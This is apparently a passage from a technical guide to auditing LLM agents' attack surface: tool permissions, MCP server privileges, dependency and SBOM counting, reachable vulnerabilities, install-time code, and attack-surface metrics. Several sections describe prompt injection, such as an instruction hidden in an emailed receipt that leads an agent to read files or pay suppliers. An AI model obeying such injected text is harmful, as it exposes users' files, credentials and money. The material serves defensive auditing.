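Pandey and colleagues say the skills in the 59% figure understate their reach, which is true if a reviewer takes the list as a full description. But an author who leaves the shell off the list also leaves its approval prompt in place, which is the cautious choice. The 304 skills that listed more than they needed may be the more serious problem, because their lists remove prompts for tools they don't need.

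MCP also has optional declarations. For example, a server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the specification requires harnesses to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The labels protect the user only if the harness acts on them, for instance by asking the user before it runs a destructive tool.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the labels of 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official MCP registry. Only 3.1% of the tools declared a destructive operation. Others may also be destructive, since 26.0% of all the tools had no labels and MCP treats an unlabeled tool as destructive. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labeled every one. Excluding that publisher raises the unlabeled share to 47.2%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no labels on 1,626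 of 2,766 tools, or 58.8%. The samples differ, but missing labels are so common in both that an auditor can learn little about a particular tool from the lack of one.

### How Android differs

Android enforces the permissions it gives apps. For most permissions, the service that holds the data refuses requests from apps without the right one. For some others, Android adds the app to an operating system group that has the necessary access, as *PolyScope* (2020) explains. An auditor can therefore treat an app's permissions as an upper limit on its access to the resources they protect, apart from flaws in Android itself. The user doesn't always approve these permissions, because Android grants some automatically.

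Enforcement also changes the mistakes that developers make. Pandey and colleagues cite research on Android apps, browser extensions and Alexa skills in which the most common error was requesting too many permissions. An Android developer who forgets a permission will probably notice, because part of the app stops working, but an unnecessary permission causes no such failure. With agent skills, leaving a tool off the list breaks nothing, so developers have little reason to make the list complete.

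MCP leaves most of this checking to each server or harness. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports authorization flaws in 2,846 of 6,137 MCP servers (46.4%).

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) proposes an Android-style permission system for MCP servers. Each server comes with a list of the capabilities it needs, chosen from a set of 18 that includes reading files, running commands and making outgoing connections. The server runs in a container that starts with no privileges. Listing a capability only lets the server ask for access, and the user then approves a particular folder or web address. The container blocks any capability that isn't on the list.

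The researchers used language models to write these lists for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Among the developers who replied, 80.9% said the list was correct as written. A wrong list can break a server or give it too much access. An auditor can count an AgentBound list as a limit only for servers that run in AgentBound's container.

### Privileges that MCP servers use

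Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, used a program to search the source code of 2,562 MCP servers for privileged operations, meaning calls that use the network, the operating system, files or memory.

| Type of operation | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network, such as sending a web request | 1,438 | 56% |
| System, such as starting another program | 1,237 | 48% |
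| File, such as reading or writing | 613 | 24% |
| Memory, such as loading a code library directly | 25 | 1% |

These figures describe what the servers' code does, not what the servers are allowed to do. If an attacker replaces a local server's code in an update, the new version can usually read the user's files immediately, even if the old code had no file operations. The file count is also probably too low because the program skipped third-party packages, which many servers use to handle files.

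*My Credentials, Please* reports a higher figure for file access. A language model read summaries of the tools on 4,806 servers and found signs of file access in 2,131, or 44%. Of those, 787 were not in the file-system category, so their users might not expect them to access files. The researchers don't count them as violations, because a memory server, for example, may have a good reason to save its data to a file. The study covers only open-source servers that the researchers could install and start, and nobody has measured the accuracy of the labels behind these counts.

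Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers are riskier, because servers with 0 to 10 GitHub stars made 1,837 "API calls", far more than any other group. But the six totals in that table add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers in the study. The counts for each type of operation also match the numbers of servers above. The table almost certainly counts servers, so it mainly shows that most servers have few stars. Dividing by the number of servers in each group gives a very different picture:

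| GitHub stars | Servers | Network | System | File |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| Over 1,000 | 57 | 74% | 93% | 67% |

System and file operations are more common in the popular servers. This doesn't prove that popular servers are more dangerous, since they probably have more code and more features. Pandey and colleagues similarly found that the share of skills with notable exposure rose with popularity on both marketplaces.

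The choice of scanner can also affect the count. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested their audit program on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its static scan can't analyze JavaScript, so it found risky capabilities in both of the Python servers but in none of the seven JavaScript ones. Running the servers in a sandbox revealed risky capabilities in all nine.

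Five of the JavaScript servers had different flaws, including prompt injection and outdated packages, but all five got a sandbox score of exactly 60.7. The score may mostly reflect what any JavaScript server does when it starts.

### Recording the permissions of one agent

For a single agent, the auditor can avoid relying on any one scanner by filling in a table tool by tool. The "allowed" column should come from the running installation, including the account, the container settings and the access rights of any online service. The "needed" column should come from the tool's job, and the agent's owner should confirm it. These entries are for four of the expenses agent's tools:

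| Tool | Allowed | Needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | All files that the bookkeeper's account can open | The expenses folder | All other files, including saved passwords |
| Search the mailbox | Read, send and delete all mail | Read mail from suppliers | Sending, deleting and reading other mail |
| Add a row to the spreadsheet | Edit every spreadsheet in the company account | Edit the expenses spreadsheet | Editing all other spreadsheets |
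| Get today's date | Nothing beyond the date | The date | None |

Three of the four tools have excess permissions. The mailbox tool's are easy to overlook because the tool only searches mail, but its server holds an access token that can also send and delete it. Anyone who takes over the server can do both. The owner could replace the token with a read-only one if another tool handles outgoing email.

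The auditor should record a tool's declared permissions in a separate column or in the notes. They can reveal discrepancies, such as a "read-only" tool whose account can delete data. The auditor should move a declaration into the "allowed" column only after finding the program that enforces it and seeing that program reject a forbidden request.

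## Counting installation dependencies

A harness rule that keeps a tool inside one folder doesn't restrict the packages installed with the agent, so the auditor also needs a list of every package in the installation. That list is usually much longer than the list of dependencies the developer declared. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a comparison of ten package ecosystems in which one declared dependency typically brought in 8 to 10 transitive packages. In JavaScript projects written by coding agents, *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) found an average of 11.4 installed packages for each declared one. Some projects declared three packages and installed more than 140.

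### Resolving and counting the packages

What a framework declares doesn't settle what a user gets. *ADK Arena* (2026), a comparison of 51 agent frameworks, found 1,223 dependency specifications, or about 24 per framework. Only 35.0% of them named an exact version, and 25.5% accepted any version at all. The auditor therefore has to find the number of installed packages by installing the pinned release:

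1. Set up a clean, isolated machine with no real accounts on it, because some packages run code during installation.
2. Save the list of packages that are already there.
3. Install the pinned release without optional features, and save the name, version and hash of every package.
4. Mark each package that the agent's own metadata names as direct, and the rest as transitive. A package that the agent names and another package also requires counts as direct.
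5. Repeat the installation in a fresh environment with each optional extra, which is a named group of additional packages such as those for email support.
6. List the packages that run code during installation.
7. Match all the packages and versions against a vulnerability database, and record its date.

These commands do most of the work for an imaginary package called example-agent:

| Step | Python, with pip | JavaScript, with npm |
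|---|---|---|
| Start clean | `python -m venv audit`, then activate it | An empty folder |
| Install one exact release | `pip install --report install.json "example-agent==1.4.2"` | `npm install example-agent@1.4.2` |
| List every package | `pip freeze --all > requirements.txt` | `npm ls --all` |
| Find the direct dependencies | The `requires_dist` field for example-agent in install.json | `npm ls --depth=1` |
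| Add an optional feature | `pip install "example-agent[mail]==1.4.2"` in a new environment | Install the optional plugin beside the agent |
| Look up known flaws | `osv-scanner scan source -L requirements.txt` | `osv-scanner scan source -L package-lock.json` |

The auditor should save each command's output in the audit record, along with the versions of Python and pip or of Node.js and npm. npm can install two versions of the same package side by side, so the auditor should state in the report whether the count is of package names or of combinations of name and version.

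Packages already on the machine can cause counting errors. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) describes test machines that started with 91 packages, 71 of them from the operating system. After each project, the researchers checked that the total was 91 again. Comparing the lists of packages is safer, because the total stays the same if one package replaces another. Existing packages can also make the count too low. If the agent needs Requests, a Python library for web requests, and a suitable version is already installed, pip won't install another, so Requests won't appear among the new packages. Starting with an environment that contains little more than pip avoids this.

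Extras often share packages, so adding their totals counts some packages twice. Suppose the expenses agent has 48 packages without extras, 60 with the mail extra and 68 with the browser extra. If 53 packages are in both of the larger installations, the agent with both extras has 60 + 68 − 53 = 75 packages. The auditor should still install the two extras together, since the combination may force pip to choose different versions. An agent with six extras has 64 possible combinations, but eight installations are usually enough: one without extras, one for each extra and one with all six. The report should mention any extras that conflict and can't be installed together.

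Installing a framework with all its extras can still leave out some dependencies. *ADK Arena* found 54 links in which one agent framework depended on another. In 40 of them, the code imported the other framework but the package metadata didn't declare it. In those cases, installing the first framework doesn't install the second, and the user gets an error on reaching the feature that needs it. Many of these links may be optional integrations that users set up by hand. An auditor can see such packages in a deployed agent's installation, but one who installs only the library has to search the source code for imports that match no installed package.

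A container image may also hold software that no package manager installed, such as a program someone copied in by hand. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) proposes comparing the files in the image with the package list and examining every file that doesn't come from a listed package.

### What a software bill of materials contains

A software bill of materials (SBOM) usually records the package list in one of two standard formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. An SBOM entry for Requests might give its name, version (2.32.3), a hash of the file, and the identifier `pkg:pypi/requests@2.32.3`, which also includes the registry. A separate part of the document records which packages depend on which. A vulnerability scanner can look up each entry without access to the agent.

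The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software bills of materials (SBOMs) for software products on the EU market, with full compliance due by December 2027, according to Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) in *Mind the Gap*. They argue that SBOM formats describe in detail how to record a dependency but not which dependencies to include, so that choice is left to each SBOM program.

### Why two scanners can disagree

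Prado and colleagues ran three popular SBOM programs on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects from GitHub. They generated a new lockfile for each project and measured what share of its packages each program listed.

| Program and version | JavaScript packages listed | Rust packages listed |
|---|---|---|
| Syft 1.38.2 | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy 0.68.2 | 32.71% | 83.85% |
| cdxgen 12.0.0 | 98.72% | 99.34% |

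Syft and Trivy scored poorly on JavaScript mainly because they leave out development dependencies, the packages needed only to build or test a program. In one npm project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 development packages. It therefore covered only 31% of the packages, but the list would be complete for someone who only runs the program. However, Syft included both kinds of packages in projects that use Yarn or pnpm, two alternatives to npm.

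Trivy also tries to exclude development dependencies, but in Yarn projects it sometimes keeps a package that only an excluded development package needed. cdxgen skips any folder called "examples". It also guesses at packages from file names, which can reveal code that someone copied into the project but produced invalid entries such as "for@license". The programs sometimes use different names for the same package, so a simple comparison counts it twice.

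The tools differ most when there is no lockfile. Syft and Trivy then produce an empty SBOM, which could be misread as showing that the program has no dependencies. For JavaScript, cdxgen tries to install the packages and list the result, but for Rust it reads only the project's declarations, and its coverage falls to 3.2%.

Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, tested whether lockfiles remove the disagreement. Given the same lockfiles for Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects, Syft and Trivy produced identical lists that fully matched the lockfiles. Trivy's perfect Rust score conflicts with the 83.85% in *Mind the Gap*. The two studies used different projects and versions of Trivy, but the reason for the discrepancy isn't clear. Zhou and colleagues also got empty lists from both programs for npm's lockfile, although slightly newer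 versions of the programs could read it in the other study. An auditor should therefore check a few entries by hand before trusting any total.

Lockfiles can be hard to get for Python projects. Pip doesn't traditionally create them, and Zhou and colleagues could generate them with Poetry, another package manager, for only 42 of 220 projects. They suggest other tools, such as uv, for the rest. Saving the package list from a real installation, as in the procedure above, also works.

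Two scanners can disagree about vulnerabilities even when they agree on the packages. Zhou and colleagues gave each scanner an SBOM from its companion program and got these totals:

| Language | Vulnerabilities reported by Grype | Vulnerabilities reported by Trivy |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 148 | 109 |
| Rust | 2,864 | 2,858 |
| Ruby | 2,562 | 2,548 |
| PHP | 41 | 40 |

Since the package lists matched, the differences must come from the vulnerability databases or from how the scanners match versions to them. Three of the four gaps are tiny, but Trivy reported about a quarter fewer vulnerabilities than Grype for Python, the language of most agent frameworks. Without a common lockfile, results can differ much more. *Software Dark Matter* cites a comparison in which nine tools reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in one application.

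*The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (2024) found two smaller problems. Databases sometimes give the same flaw different identifiers, so merging two reports can count it twice. GitHub's SBOM tool also couldn't produce a dependency list for a chosen commit, so it is unsuitable for an audit pinned to one commit unless GitHub has since changed it.

For most audits, it is best to run two scanners on the same lockfile, match their results by package and version, and investigate each difference. Auditors should report both totals and whether they include development dependencies. Someone who installs a published agent normally doesn't get those packages, but a developer who builds the agent from source may. Attackers have targeted development packages too, so an audit of the developer's machine should include them.

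### Known vulnerabilities in LLM repositories

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines known flaws in the dependencies of 52 open-source language models. These repositories contain code for models rather than agents, but they use the same Python registry. The researchers read the import statements in each repository and identified 482 packages, 94 of which come with Python itself. They collected 890 vulnerabilities in these packages from the security company Snyk's database.

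The 890 vulnerabilities include flaws in any version of a package, whether or not a model uses that version. Three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, account for 632 of them (71%), so the total is a poor measure of how vulnerable any particular model is.

Liu and colleagues checked which versions the models allowed in repositories with a dependency file. Of 33 such repositories, 25 (75.8%) accepted at least one version with a known flaw, although elsewhere they report only 30 repositories with a dependency file. Among individual entries, 19.8% of the exact versions were vulnerable, compared with 28.5% of the looser ranges.

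The two percentages measure different things. An exact pin counts as vulnerable if that version has a flaw, whereas a range counts as vulnerable if any version in it does. For example, a repository that accepts version 4.0 or later of a package counts as vulnerable if 4.0 has a flaw, even if pip would now install a fixed version. The study therefore doesn't show that exact pins are safer, or how many flaws a new installation would contain.

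In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. They ran OSV-Scanner, which uses an open vulnerability database, on the 3,188 that had a Python requirements file or an npm lockfile. When a Python file gives no exact version, the scanner picks one, so a flagged version isn't always one that the skill's author chose. Of the skills whose dependencies the scanner could resolve, 49.6% had a dependency with a known CVE. For 78.3% of those skills, the CVE was already public when the author published the skill, so checking the dependencies before publication could have caught it.

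Scanning only the direct dependencies would miss many flaws. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) mapped the dependencies among 13,486 packages related to language models. On average, a critical vulnerability spread to 142.1 packages two steps away and 237.8 three steps away. More than 1,300 packages depend directly or indirectly on transformers, a library for running language models. But the map shows only which packages depend on which, not whether any of them calls the flawed code.

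A scan that finds nothing can still miss vulnerabilities that haven't been disclosed. In the study by Liu and colleagues, half of the vulnerabilities had been in their packages for more than 56.2 months before being disclosed.

### From a vulnerable version to a reachable flaw

A scanner compares version numbers but doesn't check whether the agent runs the faulty part of a package. For example, an agent that only opens PNG files may never run an image library's faulty code for opening TIFF files.

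Zhou and colleagues checked 113 reported vulnerabilities in 16 repositories by hand and confirmed only 9, so they put the false positive rate at 92.0%. They mostly use "false positive" to mean that a repository lists the flawed version as a dependency but never uses the flawed function. The 104 unconfirmed reports therefore belong in a count of vulnerable packages but not in a count of flaws that an attacker can use.

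Li and colleagues first checked whether a skill imports the vulnerable package when it runs, which was true in 44.2% of the flagged cases. They then checked whether the agent's input can reach the vulnerable function, and it could in only 3.0% of the affected skills. By contrast, they tried to exploit 22 flaws in the skills' own code in a sandbox and succeeded with 21. They conclude that skill registries should prioritize flaws in a skill's own code over alerts about its dependencies. That seems right for small skills, which often use only one or two of a package's functions. It may be less true of a large harness that uses more of each package.

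An auditor can apply the same steps to the scanner's list:

1. Check whether the agent loads the package at all when it runs.
2. Read the vulnerability notice to find the flawed function and the input that triggers the flaw.
3. Trace whether text from outside or from the model can reach that function.
4. Run the agent with such an input and see what happens.

Each step takes more work than the one before, so it makes sense to start with flaws that would let an attacker run code or read passwords. The report should keep the original scanner total, because a change to the agent can make an unreachable flaw reachable.

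### The OSCAR study of five harnesses

*Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (Ji, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) traces known vulnerabilities from the package list to their effects in a running agent. It presents OSCAR, a program that looks for realized effects. A realized effect is a security-relevant change that a known vulnerability is observed to cause in an actual run, such as a file written outside the permitted folder.

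The researchers tested five harnesses (DeepSeek Harness, Qwen-Agent, PraisonAI, Goose and OpenCode) inside ARIS, an open-source system in which agents carry out research. They pinned ARIS to one commit and scanned the resolved packages of all five harnesses with OSV-Scanner 2.6.0. They kept the flaws that normal use of the agent could reach and wrote a task for each.

| Stage | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|
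| Packages in the five installations | 5,941 | Dependency entries |
| Packages with a known flaw | 117 | Package versions |
| Known flaws in those packages | 303 | Distinct CVEs |
| Flaws that normal use can reach | 25 | Cases of a flaw in a particular harness |
| Flaws with a realized effect | 9 | Cases of a flaw in a particular harness |

The unit changes between almost every pair of rows in this table, so the numbers can't be read as a series of shrinking shares. There are more CVEs (303) than package versions (117) because one version can have several flaws. The 25 reachable cases are not a share of the 303 CVEs, because the same CVE counts again in each harness that has it. If every flaw were in all five harnesses, the 303 CVEs would make 1,515 cases. The last two rows share a unit, and 9 of the 25 reachable cases (36%) had an effect.

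The nine cases involve only five distinct CVEs:

| Component | Identifier | Harnesses affected | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| mobile-mcp, an MCP server for mobile devices | CVE-2026-33989 | DeepSeek Harness, Qwen-Agent, PraisonAI | Saved a screenshot outside the intended folder |
| Requests | CVE-2024-47081 | Qwen-Agent, PraisonAI, OpenCode | Put a stored login credential into the model's input |
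| FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers | CVE-2026-32871 | Goose | Put an administrator's data into the model's input without authorization |
| Mammoth, a document converter | CVE-2025-11849 | Goose | Changed files outside the permitted area |
| GitPython, a library for code repositories | CVE-2026-44243 | OpenCode | Wrote an illegal path that a tool later returned to the model |

To find these effects, the researchers ran each task with the vulnerable version of the component and again with the fixed version. They kept the task, tool input, settings and outside services the same, and ran each version three times. In one comparison, a user asks the agent to take a screenshot and save it to the location given in a settings file. That location is `../escape.png`, which is outside the permitted folder. Version 0.0.48 of mobile-mcp saved the file there, while version 0.0.49 blocked the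 save.

The fixed run shows what would have happened without the flaw, which matters because agents behave differently from run to run and an odd result in a single run could have another cause. OSCAR also compares each difference with the behavior that the fix was meant to change, since a new release may include unrelated changes. In a separate test with 50 labeled cases, OSCAR wrongly reported one effect with the fixed runs and five without them.

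The same test shows that checking reachability alone is useful for shortening a list of flaws but doesn't reliably confirm harm. A method that only checked whether the agent could reach the flawed code found all 28 cases with an effect, but it also flagged 16 of the 22 without one. In nine of those 16, the agent reached the code but the input didn't meet the conditions for the flaw. In the other seven, the flawed code did something unusual that had no security consequence.

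The harm can also extend beyond the harness. In the OpenCode case with Requests, the library sent a login credential to the wrong server. The tool's result then included the credential, and the harness sent it to the model in the next request. With a hosted model, the credential would also reach the model's provider. In four of the nine cases, the tool's result contained no trace of the effect, so an auditor who read only what the model received would have missed it.

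Ji and colleagues built the tasks to trigger the flaws. They followed each harness's documented usage but set the screenshot path themselves. In the OpenCode case with Requests, they supplied the login credential and the server that received it. The nine cases show that these flaws can cause harm through an agent's ordinary features but, as the researchers acknowledge, not how often that would happen in daily use.

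The other 16 reachable cases aren't necessarily safe. In some, OSCAR found no effect, and in others there wasn't enough evidence to tell. The study doesn't give a count for each group. A different input might have triggered the flaw, and OSCAR can miss an effect in an outside system if it can't link the change to a particular tool call.

### Packages that run code at installation

A vulnerability scan looks for mistakes in packages, but a release can also be malicious. Every package has at least one maintainer who can publish a new version, and an attacker who takes over the maintainer's account can do the same. The scan won't flag a malicious release until somebody reports it. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* cites a 2020 catalog of 174 malicious packages found in the npm, Python and Ruby registries, and the compromised nx release described earlier is a more recent example.

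Reachability offers little protection during installation, because a package that the agent never uses can still run code and steal the passwords on the machine. Many npm packages declare scripts that run when they are installed, and Python packages distributed as source can run code while pip builds them. Prebuilt Python packages, called wheels, don't run their own code during installation, but their code can run as soon as the agent imports them. Installation code runs before the harness starts, usually with the full rights of the person installing the agent, so neither the harness's approval prompts nor a sandbox around the finished agent can stop it.

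For this risk, the total number of packages matters more than the number with known flaws. As a rough illustration, suppose that each package has an independent chance *p* of a malicious release in a given year. The chance of at least one among *n* packages is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For an invented *p* of 0.1%, the chance is about 1.2% for 12 packages and 26% for 300. Packages aren't independent, since one maintainer or company may publish dozens of them. The more than 30 Amazon packages in Fedora's list for OpenClaw probably depend on far fewer than 30 separate publishers. The auditor should therefore count publishers as well as packages where the registry identifies the publishers. The formula also assumes that the agent installs new releases as they appear. But a lockfile keeps out a later malicious release until somebody updates the lockfile.

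Skills add another way to run code at installation, because the model reads a skill's instructions, which may include a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. Li and colleagues report that the harness doesn't run a skill's installation script automatically. They found 6.6 to 22.8 times as many risky installation commands in the instructions as in the scripts. A scanner that checks only scripts and package lists would miss most of these commands. The auditor should also search the instructions and add any risky installation commands to the list of code that runs at installation.

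For packages, the list is fairly easy to make. npm's lockfile marks each package that has an installation script with the field `hasInstallScript`. In pip's installation report, a package whose download address ends in `.tar.gz` rather than `.whl` arrived as source code. For each package on the list, the auditor should record:

- its name, version and publisher
- whether it is direct or transitive
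- what its installation code does, such as compiling a file or downloading a browser
- whether the agent still works without that code

To test whether the agent works without installation code, the auditor can reinstall everything with `npm install --ignore-scripts` or `pip install --only-binary :all:`, which makes pip accept only wheels. If the agent still passes its tests, its owner can keep that setting. If a package fails, the owner can allow installation code for that package only and look for a replacement.

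## Weighting and combining the counts to compare frameworks

An auditor who counts the actions, permissions and dependencies of two frameworks will often find that one has fewer tools and the other has fewer packages. To combine the counts into a single score, the auditor has to decide how many packages are as bad as one tool, and that decision can change which framework looks safer.

### The Manadhata and Wing metric

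Jeannette Wing, who worked with Howard on the Windows measurements, later developed a more systematic metric with Pratyusa Manadhata and others. Howard's method depended on experts to pick out the features that attackers use. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System’s Attack Surface*, instead include everything through which data can enter or leave a program:

- An entry point is a function (the paper calls it a method) that receives data from outside. On a web server, the function that reads a login form is a direct entry point. The function that then checks the password is an indirect one, because it gets the data from the first function.
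- An exit point is a function that sends data out, for example by writing to a log file.
- A channel is a connection through which an attacker can reach the program, such as a network socket.
- An untrusted data item is something stored that both the program and the attacker can use from one run to the next, such as a configuration file, a cookie or a database record.

Each item gets a damage-effort ratio, which is the harm an attacker could do with the item divided by the effort of getting the access rights needed to use it. For a function, the potential damage depends on the privileges it runs with. Suppose that running as root, the Linux account with full privileges, has a damage value of 5. A root function that anyone can call without logging in has an effort of 1, so its ratio is 5/1 = 5. If the attacker has to log in first, the effort is 3 and the ratio is 5/3, or about 1.67.

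The metric adds up these ratios separately for methods, channels and data:

⟨ Σ d(*m*)/e(*m*), Σ d(*c*)/e(*c*), Σ d(*i*)/e(*i*) ⟩

Here d is damage potential and e is effort. The sums cover all methods *m* (entry and exit points together), all channels *c* and all untrusted data items *i*. The metric doesn't combine the three sums into a total.

Some evidence supports the ratio's choice of inputs. In a survey of 20 experienced Linux administrators, 90% agreed that a function's privileges indicate how much damage an attacker could do with it, and 70% agreed that the ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use an item. Manadhata and colleagues also analyzed 110 Microsoft security bulletins and found that flaws in code with higher privileges tended to get higher severity ratings, while flaws that required more access got lower ones.

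These results support the direction of the weights but not their size, so they don't show that root should count as 5 rather than 50. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, call the choice of numbers subjective and say that nobody can automate it.

### Two FTP servers

Manadhata and colleagues used the metric to compare ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2, two open-source file-transfer programs. They found entry and exit points by searching the source code for functions that call standard input and output routines, and found channels and files by watching the programs run. They didn't look for indirect entry points, so the method sums are too low.

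| Dimension | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD | Smaller surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 312.99 | 392.33 | ProFTPD |
| Channels | 1.00 | 1.00 | Equal |
| Data | 18.90 | 17.60 | Wu-FTPD |

The ranking of ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD depends on the dimension, so there is no overall winner. The researchers recommend ProFTPD to someone worried about an attacker gaining higher privileges on the computer, and Wu-FTPD to someone worried about the files on the server.

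Wu-FTPD uses 23 files that require root access (effort 5), 12 that require an ordinary login (effort 3) and 9 that anyone can use (effort 1). Every file has a damage value of 1, so the data score is 23/5 + 12/3 + 9/1 = 17.6. ProFTPD uses 42 files to Wu-FTPD's 44, but scores higher because anyone can use 12 of its files.

The paper gives the method figure for ProFTPD as 312.99, but its printed counts and weights give 322.00. It also gives a result of 522.00 for Courier, one of two mail servers it compares, but the printed formula comes to 473.67. Neither correction changes a ranking. Readers can find these errors only because the researchers published their counts and weights.

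A ranking depends on the weights. Manadhata and colleagues tested this by keeping the lowest privilege level at 3 and varying the step between successive levels. They varied the step between levels of access rights in the same way.

| Privilege step | Access step | ProFTPD methods | Wu-FTPD methods | Smaller surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 349.7 | 444.6 | ProFTPD |
| 17 | 6 | 1,785.3 | 1,672.1 | Wu-FTPD |

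ProFTPD always has the smaller sum when the privilege step is 1 or 2, and Wu-FTPD always does when it is 15 or more. In between, the result depends on the access step. A larger privilege step counts against ProFTPD because it runs many functions under a special account that can reach every file on the server, while Wu-FTPD runs more of its functions as an ordinary user.

A privilege step of 17 makes root about 12 times as damaging as an ordinary account, which is plausible. The researchers recommend a medium step, from about 3 to 14, so that both privileges and access rights affect the result. But their published comparison uses a step of only 1, which is in the range where ProFTPD always has the smaller method surface. That finding is therefore weaker than it looks when reported to two decimal places.

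### What the formal result proves

*A Formal Model for A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing, 2007) proves two theorems about comparing systems. Suppose system A has every method, channel and untrusted data item that system B has, plus at least one more. Then every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A allows at least one that B doesn't.

The other theorem covers two systems, A and B, that have the same items, but some items do more damage or take less effort to use in A than in B. Every potential attack on B is then also a potential attack on A, written attacks(A) ⊇ attacks(B).

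Both theorems assume that the systems are similar, face the same attacker in the same environment, and are equal in every other respect. A "potential attack" is any sequence of actions in which data enters or leaves the system, so an ordinary login counts as one. The theorems are therefore nearly true by definition, because a system with more ways in and out allows more sequences that use them. They don't show how many of those sequences would do harm.

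The theorems also don't apply to the numerical sums. ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD are different programs, and neither contains all of the other's functions, so the theorems can't be used to rank them. They are useful for comparing two versions of one agent. If the September version has every tool and permission from June and adds a tool for deleting files, its surface is larger whatever the weights. If it also drops the calendar tool, the theorems no longer establish which version has the larger surface.

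The sums also assume that every method has a flaw an attacker can exploit. A full risk estimate would multiply each ratio by the probability of such a flaw. Nobody can estimate that probability well, so the metric sets it to 1. This is much like assuming that a model will follow any injected instruction. The assumption is cautious, but it means that careful testing does not lower the sums.

The researchers also describe a case in which their metric conflicts with common sense. A system with 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, scores 1,000. A system with a single entry point whose ratio is 999 scores 999, although it seems far more dangerous. They didn't expect such extremes among similar systems, but it is easy to find two agents that do the same job, one with a shell and one without.

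### Applying the metric to an agent

Most of the metric's parts have a counterpart in an agent:

| In the metric | In an agent | For the invented expenses agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A tool that brings outside text into the context | Search the mailbox |
| Exit point | A tool that sends data out | Send an email |
| Channel | A route by which an attacker's text or commands arrive | The company mailbox |
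| Untrusted data item | Stored material that outsiders can influence and the agent later reads | Saved notes, shared files |
| Damage potential | What the tool's permissions allow | Paying any supplier |
| Effort | What the attacker needs to get text to the model, plus any approval | Sending a receipt by email |

The metric covers attacks that send data into a program or take data out of it. A malicious dependency arrives as part of the program, so it doesn't fit the metric, and the package count should stay separate.

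Effort is the hardest part of the original metric to transfer to agent frameworks. There, effort means getting access rights, such as a login. But a supplier who hides an instruction in a receipt doesn't need an account on the bookkeeper's laptop. Once the receipt is in the model's context, an instruction that triggers the file-reading tool is no harder to write than one that triggers the tool for saving notes, so access rights no longer distinguish one tool from another.

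It makes more sense to assign effort to the channel. This is a plausible order, from least effort to most:

1. Email to a public address, which anyone can send.
2. A web page, which anyone can publish but which the agent has to visit.
3. A group chat that the attacker has to join.
4. An internal document that only employees can edit.
5. An MCP server that somebody has to install.

An approval prompt adds effort for a particular tool, since the attacker also needs an employee to click "yes". The attacker may also have to try several wordings before one works, but the effort this takes depends on the model and the attacker's skill, which the metric leaves out. Live tests measure that effort better.

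Even with sensible values, dividing damage by effort can give the same ratio to tools that differ greatly in the damage they can do. Suppose reading a file has a damage value of 1 and an effort of 1, while paying a supplier has a damage value of 10 and, because of the approval prompt, an effort of 10. Both tools have a ratio of 1, even though only the payment tool can empty the company's bank account. The auditor should report damage and effort in separate columns so that the owner can see which tools depend on an approval prompt.

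### One weight that reverses a ranking

In an invented example, agent A has five read-only tools and a shell, and agent B has forty read-only tools. If each read-only tool has a weight of 1 and the shell has a weight of *w*, A scores 5 + *w* and B scores 40. The scores are equal when *w* = 35.

| Weight of the shell | Agent A | Agent B | Larger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 40 | B |
| 35 | 40 | 40 | Equal |
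| 100 | 105 | 40 | A |

An auditor who wants B to look safer can give the shell a weight of 100, and one who prefers A can give it 4. The weight given to the read-only tools matters just as much. Iyer and Babu's risk-weighted count gives low-risk tools 0 and high-risk tools 4, so A scores 4 and B scores 0. B now looks safer even though the shell's weight is only 4.

No experiment has established the right value of *w*. An auditor can sometimes avoid choosing one by comparing operations instead of tools. If A's shell can read everything that B's forty tools can read, A can do all that B can and more, so A has the larger surface at any weight. If some of B's tools use online accounts whose passwords A doesn't have, each agent can do something the other can't, and the auditor still has to choose a weight.

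Anyone who publishes a weighted score should therefore also publish the weights and counts, vary the weights, and report where the ranking changes. For these two agents, they would report that A scores higher if the shell has more than 35 times the weight of a read-only tool, so that readers can decide whether they agree with that weighting.

*MCP Poses Security Risks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, summarizes a study that estimated how risk increases as an agent uses more MCP servers. The formula behind the estimates wasn't disclosed, so nobody can check them or apply them to another agent.

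### Comparing frameworks without a single score

It is usually safer to leave the counts in a table. Suppose an auditor builds the same weather agent on three imaginary frameworks:

| Count | Framework X | Framework Y | Framework Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels that carry outside text | 2 | 3 | 2 |
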